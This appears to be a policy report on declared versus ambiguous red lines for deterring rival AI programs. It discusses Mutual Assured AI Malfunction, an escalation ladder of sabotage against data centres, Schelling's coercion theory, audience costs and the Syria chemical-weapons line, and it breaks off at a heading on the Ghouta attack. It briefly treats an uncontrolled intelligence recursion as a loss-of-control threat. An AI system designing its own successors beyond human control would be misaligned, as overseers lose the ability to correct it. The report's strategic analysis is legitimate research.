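# Declared and ambiguous red lines in deterring rival AI programs

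## Threatening a rival's AI program: the proposal and the parts of a red line

A red line is a limit that one state sets for another, on the understanding that crossing it will bring a response. The limit may be a border, a class of weapon or a stage in a technical program. American and Israeli leaders drew red lines over Syria's chemical weapons and Iran's uranium enrichment, and since 2025 security writers have debated whether governments should draw them for artificial intelligence as well. A government that came to see a rival's AI program as a danger to its survival could announce which developments would make it attack. Or it could practise strategic ambiguity by deliberately leaving unclear what would provoke an attack, what form the attack would take, or whether the state has the means or the will to carry it out.

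Strategists have argued over that choice since the early nuclear age, mostly about territory and bombs. AI is a less obvious thing to threaten an attack over, because much of what a leading AI company does is ordinary commerce. This section therefore starts with the reasons for making the threat.

### Why a state might make the threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set off the debate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They give governments two reasons to fear another country having superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

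One is domination, which they expect could come in two degrees. A state might gain a weapon that overwhelms its rivals in every contest short of nuclear war, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a whole country's infrastructure at once. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which would also neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack, and submarines hidden at sea do much to guarantee that ability. AI that could locate every submarine, or an effective missile defence, would remove that guarantee. These weapons do not exist, so all of this is conjecture. More broadly, they worry that a state with superintelligence could speed up all of its military research at once, and its rivals would not know which weapon to prepare for.

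The other reason is accident. Even a rival with no hostile intentions may build a system it cannot control, and the harm would not stop at its borders. Hendrycks and colleagues associate this danger above all with an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their own successors. Such a recursion is a leading candidate for a red line. They write that running one at full speed with present safeguards would likely lead to a loss of control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even a state's allies would have good cause for alarm.

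A rival with a powerful enough AI system would have everyone else at its mercy if it kept control of the system, and would put everyone in danger, itself included, if it lost control. A frightened government therefore does not have to work out which of the two it faces before it decides to act. It does have to work out what would reassure it, because the two fears call for different reassurances. Safer methods of development could calm the fear of an accident but not the fear of domination. They might even make the fear of domination worse, since a rival that can steer its AI reliably is more formidable. Promises of good behaviour do not help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful ends.

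Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that one state could pull decisively ahead, and point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one too large to close. No developer has yet completed such a recursion, so this forecast may be wrong.

For deterrence to work, governments must believe this claim or think it likely enough to plan around, but the claim need not be true. Wildeford, Delaney and a third critic, David Abecassis, question this too, because they are not sure that governments have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. That is a fair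 point, but routine spying is low-risk and deniable, so a government's readiness to do it is poor evidence that it would bomb a nuclear power's data centre.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation they expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage.

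The proposal partly describes the present, since the authors hold that MAIM already exists. Advanced AI development is hard to protect because it relies on large, expensive data centres that rivals can find and reach. They estimate that burying these would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be exposed to spies and hackers. A state that tries for a monopoly must therefore assume that someone will disable its project before it finishes. In their view, this works without a treaty as long as governments recognise the position they are in.

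The responses open to a threatened state form an escalation ladder, ranked from mild to severe. The lowest rung is espionage. Next is covert sabotage, which the attacker hopes to keep hidden or at least deniable, followed by overt cyberattack, which the victim can plainly see. Then come physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. In the authors' example of such a ladder, thresholds separate the rungs, so that a move from hidden to open sabotage, or from open sabotage to explosives, is recognisable. They think physical attack is probably unnecessary. They also want rivals to share an understanding of the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

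The ladder ranks responses but does not specify what would trigger each one. Under the 2025 paper's looser standard for triggers, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. Critics have emphasized this gap, which is central to the dispute over whether MAIM is clear enough to deter anyone.

The rest of the proposal advises states on how to keep the standoff from escalating. They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. They should avoid fortifying them, because even a rumour of fortification could persuade a rival that it is running out of time to act. They should also accept some form of inspection, so that outsiders can distinguish a project that threatens them from a data centre answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time and give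 rivals a reason to accept verification, and do not mean it to last for decades.

MAIM resembles MAD less closely than its name suggests, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state under MAIM threatens to act before its rival's project is complete. The nearest parallel Hendrycks and Khoja offer is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The threatening state therefore needs to notice the dangerous project in time and still be able to reach it, whereas nuclear retaliation requires weapons that survive the first strike.

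Barnett and Scher (2025) make that condition central to their assessment of a very similar scenario, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls "Threat of Sabotage". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They argue that the scenario stays stable only while states can see into one another's projects and interfere with them. Security would therefore have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but poor enough to let foreign governments in. AI development now depends on many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects easier to observe and sabotage, but they warn that this could change. They rate the scenario's risk of war as high, the same as for an American national race for AI dominance. They rate its risk of losing control of AI as middling, compared with high for the race. These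 ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they favour a different policy, an internationally agreed halt. Still, the pattern is plausible, because threats of sabotage may both slow AI development and make war more likely.

### The vocabulary of threats

Most of the terms in this debate go back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, restates them for military readers, who in her view often misuse them. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, such as a sign warning burglars that a house has an alarm. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop doing it, as when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic pressure in 1956 to make Britain, France and Israel halt their attack on Egypt.

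Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of that book, says that deterrence and compellence differ in timing and initiative. A driver who wants to block a road can park across it and leave the other driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it, fast enough that only the other driver can prevent the collision. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can always put off complying. It also has to specify how far the target must go, and "go back" is vaguer than "stop where you are". Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

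Either sort of threat can work by punishment or by denial. Punishment means threatening pain, as when a nuclear power promises to destroy an attacker's cities. Denial means convincing the other side that its action will fail. Biddle's example is NATO's ground exercises, which are supposed to show Russia that an invasion would not succeed. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future danger. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard case, because Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack. Strategists reserve "preemptive" for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack, such as Israel's against Egypt in 1967.

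MAIM combines several of these categories. The threat is a deterrent, it works mainly by denial (the rival's project will not succeed), and carrying it out would be a preventive attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemption" because they argue that states would see a rival's approach to superintelligence as an imminent threat. Governments can justify a strike against an imminent attack much more easily than one against a danger some years off, so accepting the word "preemption" concedes part of the case for a strike, namely that the danger is imminent.

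The reliance on denial invites an objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues. A state loses its program whether it gives it up or presses on and suffers sabotage, so it may as well press on. By the definition of deterrence that Biddle takes from Karl Mueller, the target has to expect to end up worse off for acting than for holding back, and a sabotaged state may be worse off by little more than the money it wasted. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful without stopping the whole program. If rivals tie it to the most dangerous methods, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones, and a state that insists on the dangerous route must spend heavily on protection, which slows it down. This seems right, but it makes the deterrent more modest. It also makes the trigger matter more, since a threat can steer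 a rival towards safer methods only if the rival knows which methods will bring sabotage.

Warning a rival against work that no laboratory has begun is deterrence, but once the work is under way, the same warning is a demand to stop and has all the difficulties of compellence. A writer for the Atlantic Council argues that deterrence rests on the threat of force, so once a state has to use force, deterrence has failed and compellence has begun. By that test, the middle rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are compellent when states use them as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, to signal growing discomfort and a readiness to go further.

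Sabotage that the victim mistakes for bad luck does not persuade anyone of anything. Schelling called such direct use of power brute force, because it does not depend on a decision by the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can deter a developer who does not know who is responsible, since a developer who expects failure has reason to hesitate whoever causes it. But the developer must suspect that somebody is causing it.

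### Five parts of a red line

A red line has several parts, and a government can make some of them clear while leaving others unclear, though people tend to classify whole red lines as clear or unclear.

The **trigger** is the act or development that counts as crossing the line. In the 1950s Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that an attack on Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese mainland, might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Taiwan. Schelling uses this as an example of deliberate ambiguity. A trigger can also sound definite but leave a key term undefined. Tandler observed in *The Thin Red Line* (2012) that Washington insisted Iran must not acquire a nuclear weapon but had not defined "acquisition", which might mean an assembled bomb or only the material and skill to make one quickly.

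A trigger identifies the conduct that will bring an attack and, by implication, the conduct that will not. Schelling insists in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target has to understand both, because it has no reason to comply if it will be hurt whatever it does. This requirement is awkward for AI, because a state that threatens a rival's most advanced work has to convince the rival that less advanced work is safe, and the same data centre may house both.

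The **response** is what the threatening state does after the trigger. Under the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member is bound only to take "such action as it deems necessary", so the trigger is fairly firm while the response is left to each member. American warnings to Iran in 2021 left both vague. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes the American envoy Robert Malley, who said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances came "too close for comfort". He did not say how close that was or what the United States would do.

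**Capability** is the means to carry out the response. A state can display it, hide it or let others guess. Displaying missiles doesn't make them less effective, but a state that shows how it can get into a rival's systems to sabotage them tells the rival what to repair. Even a government that wanted to be open about everything else would therefore have a reason to keep this capability secret.

**Will** is the readiness to carry out the threat. It is the hardest part to convey, because declaring it proves little. Schelling observes that a country cannot truly commit itself with words alone. It has to make it harder for itself to back down, for instance by stationing troops where an attack would hit them or by staking its leaders' reputation.

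That last device depends on the **audience**, the people who hear the threat. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose political support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. A private message to the rival carries less of that risk. A government can also choose whom to address. In Schelling's reading, President Kennedy deliberately aimed his October 1962 broadcast about the missiles in Cuba at the Soviet Union, which made the crisis a quarrel between superpowers, and Moscow's reply the next day treated it as an American affront to Cuba to avoid committing itself further. A government can also limit who hears the threat. During the dispute over Iran's program, a writer for the Washington Institute hoped that Israel and the United States would reach quiet understandings about red lines "that are not made public".

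Even if each part could only be stated or unstated, there would be thirty-two combinations, and in practice each is a matter of degree. Four historical examples show the variety. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, discuss two of them together: President Obama's threat to retaliate if Syria used chemical weapons, and the line that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew on a chart at the United Nations to show how far Iran would be allowed to enrich uranium. Obama's warning became notorious after the Syrian regime's gas attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in the summer of 2013, which Lewis and Tertrais (2017), in *The Thick Red Line*, say had "potentially profound consequences for deterrence". The other two are Israel's policy on its own nuclear arsenal and American policy on Taiwan.

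| Case | Said in public | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2012–2013 (United States) | The trigger: moving or using chemical weapons on some scale | The exact response, and how much use would count |
| Israel's own arsenal | That Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region | The capability: whether Israel has them |
| Israel's line for Iran, 2012 | The trigger: a stage of uranium enrichment | The response: Netanyahu only implied force |
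| Taiwan (United States) | Opposition to any attempt to settle the island's status by force | The response: whether American forces would fight |

Labelling a whole policy "declared" or "ambiguous" hides the choices governments made about each part of it. Commentators usually describe the US red line in Syria as declared and US policy on Taiwan as ambiguous, but in both cases the United States left its response open. Israel has been silent about its own nuclear arsenal while drawing a red line for Iran on a chart.

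### Ambiguity and its lookalikes

A rival hears only the words, and the same unclear words can come from several different situations. Ambiguity is deliberate when a government knows what it is leaving open and has a reason for doing so, but much ambiguity is unplanned. Schelling notes that most commitments are ambiguous in detail, more often because nobody can define them exactly than because somebody chose to blur them. For example, no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, even if it has declared that border sacred.

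Carelessness can also make a red line ambiguous, as when a threat relies on the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The term usually means something like AI with human-level ability across most tasks, but developers and governments use it in incompatible ways. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend ambiguity as a legitimate tool of deterrence, concede that a threat to sabotage a rival's program once it reaches "AGI" would be vacuous. A government that made this threat would have no decision to conceal from its rival, and could not explain even in private what it was leaving open or why.

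A red line can be secret and still be precise. The Israeli-American understandings that the Washington Institute's writer hoped for might have specified particular centrifuges and sites. Whether a secret line can deter a rival depends on whether the rival knows about it. A line communicated privately to the rival can deter as well as a public one, and perhaps better. If a government tells only its allies, the line can help them coordinate but cannot deter the rival.

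A bluff is a threat that a state does not intend to carry out, however clearly it is worded. The war in Ukraine has produced a long argument over whether Russia's red lines are bluffs. In The Cipher Brief's *Are Putin's Red Lines Real Threats or Hollow Bluffs?*, the former CIA director David Petraeus held that Ukraine had crossed every line Moscow had drawn and that the threat had proved hollow. DePetris (2024), in *The claim that Russia doesn't possess any solid red lines*, rejects that conclusion as unsupported by the evidence. The disagreement is hard to settle because a leader who does not respond may have been bluffing, or his real line may lie further on than his opponents have gone. The same doubt would apply to any AI red line whose first crossing went unanswered, and even more to one worded so loosely that the state that drew it could deny that anyone had crossed it.

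### The other meaning of "AI red line"

A search for "AI red lines" mostly turns up scientists and campaigners using the phrase for things that no one should build or do with AI. A campaign that began in September 2025 asks governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. These proposed prohibitions would bind everyone who signed, including the states that proposed them. Unlike the red lines in this report, they do not involve a threat to attack anyone.

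IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of international meetings of AI scientists, puts the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will not cross the lines. Under MAIM a developer in effect carries a burden of proof too, since a rival's belief that the project is too dangerous is enough to prompt sabotage. But there the rival sets the standard, judges the evidence and carries out the sabotage.

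The two kinds of line can forbid the same thing, and one may become the other. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine states agreeing on limits, verifying them, and threatening to disable any project that breaks the agreement. A prohibition enforced that way would also be a deterrent red line, though the target would have helped define what triggers it.

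## The argument for a declared line

People who want governments to announce their red lines make three claims, and a reader can accept some without the others. The first is that a rival can avoid only the conduct it can identify as forbidden. The second is that a rival is more likely to believe a threat a leader has made in public. The third is that a government that fixes its line in advance gives its allies, officials and armed forces time to prepare.

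### Knowing what to avoid

During the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, Singh (2012) argued in *Defining Our Red Lines* that red lines help diplomacy and prevent conflict, and he rejected the charge that they lead automatically to war. He noted that Iran's government had acted cautiously despite its bluster. A cautious opponent is the kind most likely to stop at a clear limit. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025), who study the opening moves of international crises, find some indication that the early stages are the most volatile, because often neither side yet knows where the other's red lines are.

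Advocates of clear warnings often cite two wars, but both are weaker evidence than they seem, and nobody can say whether a plain warning would have stopped either invasion. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded that June. But North Korea had been asking Stalin to back an invasion since well before Acheson spoke. In July 1990 the American ambassador in Baghdad, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait, and his army invaded about a week later. But according to the historians Hal Brands and David Palkki, Saddam had long believed that the United States was conspiring against him, so he probably did not mistake Glaspie's courtesies for permission.

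Economic sanctions offer a larger sample. In data that Clifton Morgan and colleagues collected on sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000, 74 percent of the threats were specific about what the target had to do, and only 47 percent were specific about the penalty. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often than the rest, which fits the claim that clear demands help. But governments may also be more specific when they are more serious, and trade embargoes are very different from air strikes.

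Clarity depends on the kind of limit as well as on the wording. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling making this point about poison gas. A rule allowing "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Armies might have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning. Schelling concedes that some of these rules might have made sense, and that many might have been fairer to both sides than a total ban. But with so many possible rules, a government that chose one could not be confident that its enemy had chosen the same one. "No gas" stood out from the rest and left no room for a small violation that might pass for a misunderstanding.

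In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling had already given such conspicuous stopping places a general role in bargaining, and later writers call them focal points. A retreating army can make its stand at a river, and its enemy will expect it to, because the river is the one line it can fall back to without seeming ready to fall back further. If the army stopped in the open field beyond, the stop would look temporary.

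The gas example supports simple limits more directly than declared ones. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 publicly promised to answer gas with gas, but Schelling describes the restraint as voluntary and reciprocal, resting only on the threat of retaliation in kind. Announcing a limit doesn't make it simple, and enemies can keep to a simple limit that neither has announced. Declaring a line is most useful where nothing in the situation suggests where it should be, but a line set only by announcement is also the easiest to cross in small steps.

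### What a stated limit leaves open

The main objection to declared lines is that a rival may take a stated limit as permission for everything short of it. The rival can then use salami tactics, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke the threatened response. Schelling jokes that a child must have invented these tactics. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which is not yet being "in" the water. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. By the time he is swimming, his parents cannot say when he disobeyed.

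*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article about territorial expansion, defines the tactic as a series of faits accomplis. In a fait accompli, one side deliberately changes the existing situation without the other's consent, such as by building a fort on disputed ground, and leaves the other side to accept the change or try to reverse it. The defender had hoped to make the challenger choose between restraint and war, but now has to make that choice itself. Unlike in a one-off seizure, the stakes of each step in a salami campaign also include the steps that may follow.

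Repeated small violations can make a threat less credible, as well as eroding the territory it protects. A writer for War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, cites North Korea's history of limited attacks, each too small to provoke retaliation from the United States and South Korea. Every unanswered attack gives the North some reason to think that their commitment to retaliate has gaps.

Political scientist Dan Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can simply take and a defender trying to set red lines that prevent this. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that he counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. Over the same period, he found only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand over territory.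 In his earlier study, two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of border whose position was unclear. Since 1945, challengers have more often seized a small region and then tried to avoid a war over it, according to Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*.

With Nicholas Miller, Altman applied the same thinking to nuclear programs, where a state creeps towards a bomb instead of across a border. They identify four flaws that a proliferating state can exploit:

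- An *arbitrary* line falls at a point much like the points on either side of it. If the limit is 3,000 centrifuges, one more centrifuge changes nothing that anyone would fight over.
- An *imprecise* line leaves room to argue about where it runs. A threat against any "nuclear weapons program" has this flaw, because, as Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out, governments have no accepted definition of the activities or technologies that make up such a program.
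- An *incomplete* line closes one route and leaves another open. A state that may not extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel can enrich uranium instead.
- An *unverifiable* line is one that a rival can cross unseen. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than a reactor, and the work of assembling a warhead is easier to hide than either.

A government can rarely avoid all four. A line against nuclear tests is clear, and distant instruments can detect an underground explosion, but a state that crosses it already has a bomb. An earlier line, at enrichment, leaves time to act but also covers work that many countries do to fuel power stations. The same dilemma will arise for any technology with both ordinary and dangerous uses.

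Altman's findings weaken the case for declared lines less than they first appear to. His land-grab figures cover only seizures that took place, so they show where lines fail but not how often they hold. Long salami campaigns, in which one state takes another's territory in repeated slices, are also rare. His data include only a handful since 1918, among them Germany's in the 1930s and one in the India-China dispute around 1960. If challengers look for grey areas, a defender who leaves the whole limit vague gives them a larger one. On this evidence, a government should draw its lines better and has little to gain from keeping them secret.

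Even a well-drawn line has limits. In slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman warns that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea". He often prefers a tripwire, a small force placed where the rival cannot advance without shooting at it, as Western troops in Berlin were during the Cold War. But deploying a tripwire can provoke the rival, and tripwires suit territory better than laboratories, because no state can station troops in its rival's research program. International inspectors may be the nearest equivalent, since expelling them is conspicuous, as when North Korea did so in 2002.

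In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, James Lebovic (2016) argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set the line. He sees this as the same preference for tangible indicators that led Cold War analysts to count missiles and neglect Soviet intentions. He is right that the danger posed by a given number of centrifuges depends on who has them. But a threatened government can count centrifuges, while it can only guess at intentions, which may change with the next leader. A line based on equipment is a crude measure of danger, but both sides can check whether it has been crossed.

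### Staking a leader's reputation

A rival may understand a threat and still not believe it. The best-known account of how public threats become believable is a mathematical model in the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). The model treats a crisis as a war of attrition. Until one side attacks or gives way, each leader can keep raising the stakes and wait for the other to yield. Giving way carries an audience cost, which is higher the longer the dispute has been in public view.

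Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader regards war as a loss of 10 and quiet concession on the first day as a loss of 4. Each week of public confrontation adds 2 to the loss from conceding. After three weeks the two losses are equal, and from then on the leader, who at first preferred to concede, would rather fight. The confrontation also gives a rival who understands these incentives evidence of the leader's resolve, since a leader who expected to concede would have done so early, when the loss was smaller.

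The second effect, which Fearon calls lock-in, is dangerous. If both leaders pass the point of no return before either has learned how determined the other is, they will fight over something that neither thought worth a war when the crisis began.

In a further article in 1997, Fearon distinguished two ways of showing resolve. A leader *ties hands* by doing something that will harm him only if he fails to carry out his threat, such as declaring a public red line. A leader *sinks costs* by spending resources up front that he can't recover whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. The advantage of tying hands is that the leader loses nothing if the rival complies. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a higher risk of war. The model also implies that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Fearon admitted that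 this does not fit the historical record, in which leaders often make vague threats and later back down. He suggested several reasons why they might avoid a full commitment, including the risk that a hawkish ally would take it as a promise of unconditional support.

Audience costs also require an audience that knows what happened. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, therefore argue that they depend on a free press as well as on elections. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, models how citizens judge a leader's policy when the opposition has reasons to mislead them and the media may be biased. On either account, threats from a leader who controls the press should be less credible, although some scholars think that powerful elites can punish an autocrat much as voters punish an elected leader.

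For more than a decade, this literature had little direct evidence that voters punish empty threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided some with a survey experiment on American adults. Respondents read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out but sent no troops. The invader ended up in control in both versions, and Tomz assigned them at random, so the empty threat could account for any difference in the answers. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of those who read that he had stayed out, a gap of roughly 16 percentage points. The penalty appeared across a wide range of scenarios and grew with the level of escalation.

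A sixteen-point loss would worry any president, but a leader deciding whether to honour a threat has to compare it with the political damage from fighting, which Tomz did not measure. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) makes this criticism and reports experiments that recorded approval after every outcome, including war. The size of the penalty also depends on what people believe about the war the president avoided. In the experiments in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), some respondents were told that Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. These respondents thought less of a president who had simply stayed out, so their opinion fell by less when he made a threat and then backed down. The penalty Tomz measured may therefore partly reflect a judgment of the president's competence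 as well as a dislike of broken promises.

A red line also implies a promise to leave the rival alone if it stays on its own side. If voters value consistency, they should punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Levy and colleagues (2015) tested this experimentally in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* and found a smaller penalty for breaking a promise of restraint than for backing down from a threat. A public line may therefore bind a leader to attack more firmly than it binds him to hold back, which is a problem because the rival needs to believe both the threat and the promise.

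Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs in real crises have mostly not found them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of them. No public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat in these crises. Voters cared about the results of a policy and about national honour, whether or not the leader had made a threat. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, studied a dozen great-power crises and found no evidence that audience costs mattered in them.

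Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid bluffing, so the costs will be greatest in cases where no one is seen to incur them. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, find that the debate over nuclear threats neglects a similar selection problem. The defenders' reply would explain why few leaders are punished, but leaders' fear should still show up in memoirs and minutes, and Snyder and Borghard looked for that evidence too.

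Their own explanation is that leaders avoid tying their hands. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had earlier studied twentieth-century crises and found no threat that created a new commitment. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" but left themselves ways to back down. A government could say that the rival's act was not quite the one it had warned against, or that a boycott had fulfilled the threat. When leaders did issue an unambiguous ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already decided to fight, and sometimes because they wanted an excuse to.

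This last finding restores part of the case for public lines. If leaders who are unsure of their resolve prefer vague warnings, a rival who hears a precise one has reason to take it seriously, even if voters care little about consistency. But the precise warning is believable because it reflects a decision the leader has already made. The record gives little support to the idea that a government can acquire resolve by announcing it.

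### Preparing one's own side

Red lines also guide the states that draw them. The American Interest's *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (2012), despite its title, says that red lines serve both to deter and to help a government judge whether a situation is serious enough to warrant a reaction. Once leaders have decided what would trigger a response, intelligence agencies know what evidence to collect, commanders can plan and rehearse, and allies can say beforehand whether they will help. This preparation matters most against a fait accompli, which succeeds partly because the defender is still debating its importance when the chance to reverse it passes.

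Much of this preparation could go on in secret, but a public declaration gives people outside the inner circle a fixed line to rely on. A junior ally that learns the line from a public speech can plan around it without waiting for a briefing. Officials also cannot quietly move the line when it becomes inconvenient, though they can still move it openly. The American Interest complained that governments had shifted their lines on Iran so often that they were losing credibility with the Gulf states as well as with Tehran.

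The same article defines red lines as acts that "mandate" a response. Critics see the greatest danger in this mandate, because a leader draws the line before knowing the circumstances in which a rival will cross it. The crossing may be trivial or accidental, or it may come during another war or after the rival has acquired a new means of retaliation. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers, 2022), written as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, warns that an adversary can simply ignore a red line and leave the United States to follow through or back down. Obama faced that choice over Syria in 2013. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls the danger a commitment trap, because a leader may end up using force mainly to protect the credibility of the threat.

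Altman and Powers do not conclude that governments should give up red lines. One remedy is to be exact about the trigger and leave the response open, as Eisenhower and Dulles did when they promised to meet aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". The rival still knows what to avoid, and the leader can fit the response to the occasion. But voters cannot easily accuse a leader of breaking a promise he never specified, so the flexibility that protects him from an unwise war also removes much of the audience cost that was supposed to make the threat believable.

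### When declaring makes sense

The case for declaring a red line is strongest when the forbidden conduct differs in kind from what the rival is already doing, and when both governments can see the difference. The threatening state must also be able to tolerate everything the line permits. If it would feel compelled to attack a rival that had stopped just short of the line, the line is in the wrong place, and the rival gains nothing by stopping there.

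The state should also want to respond when the line is crossed, even if it had never declared the line. Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that a public promise adds little resolve to a government that lacks it, so a declaration works best when it accurately describes what the government would do anyway. Before declaring a line, the government therefore needs to carefully weigh the downsides of responding, including how the rival could retaliate. It also needs forces that can act before the rival consolidates its gain.

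Finally, the rival has to be able to comply. It needs enough control over its officers, scientists or companies to stop them at the line, and enough time to do so after it hears the warning. A rival convinced that an attack will come even if it stops has good reason to use a declared line to plan its work, hurrying or hiding it to get past the dangerous point before anyone can respond.

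## Syria, 2012 to 2013: a declared line that was crossed

By August 2012 Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, had been fighting an uprising for seventeen months. His army held a large stock of chemical weapons, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, and his government had threatened to use them if foreigners attacked. On 20 August a reporter asked President Obama whether he might send American forces to secure the weapons. Obama replied that he had not ordered any military action, but that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" (White House, 2012). He said that crossing it would change his calculus and bring "enormous consequences".

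The trigger covered both moving and using the weapons, but only above an amount that Obama did not specify. He did not say how he would respond, and the Century Foundation, an American think tank, notes that he never explicitly pledged to retaliate. Many people heard a firmer threat. Klapper's *Obama calls WMD his 'red line' in Syria* (2012), an Associated Press story published the next day, described the line as the point at which the administration could feel forced to intervene militarily. The New York Times reported the following May that Obama's advisers had wanted a warning that would frighten Assad without committing the president to any particular action, and that the phrase "red line" surprised them. If so, the vagueness was partly deliberate and partly a result of Obama speaking off the cuff.

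Obama soon stopped treating the movement of chemical weapons as a crossing of his red line. In September 2012 his defense secretary, Leon Panetta, said that Syria had moved some of its weapons, apparently to guard them better, which gave the United States little reason to punish it. In December, after American intelligence agencies saw signs that Syrian units were preparing sarin, Obama gave another public warning, but he mentioned only use of the weapons. By April 2013 the White House was defining the line as using the weapons or handing them to terrorists.

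Reports of small gas attacks had begun by then. On 25 April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the regime had used sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted firmer proof before acting. On 13 June it announced with high confidence that the regime had used chemical weapons several times, and estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. Officials said Obama's calculus had changed and he would give the armed opposition direct military support. Assad could now see that the United States responded to small attacks by giving his enemies more help, but not by launching air strikes.

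### The Ghouta attack

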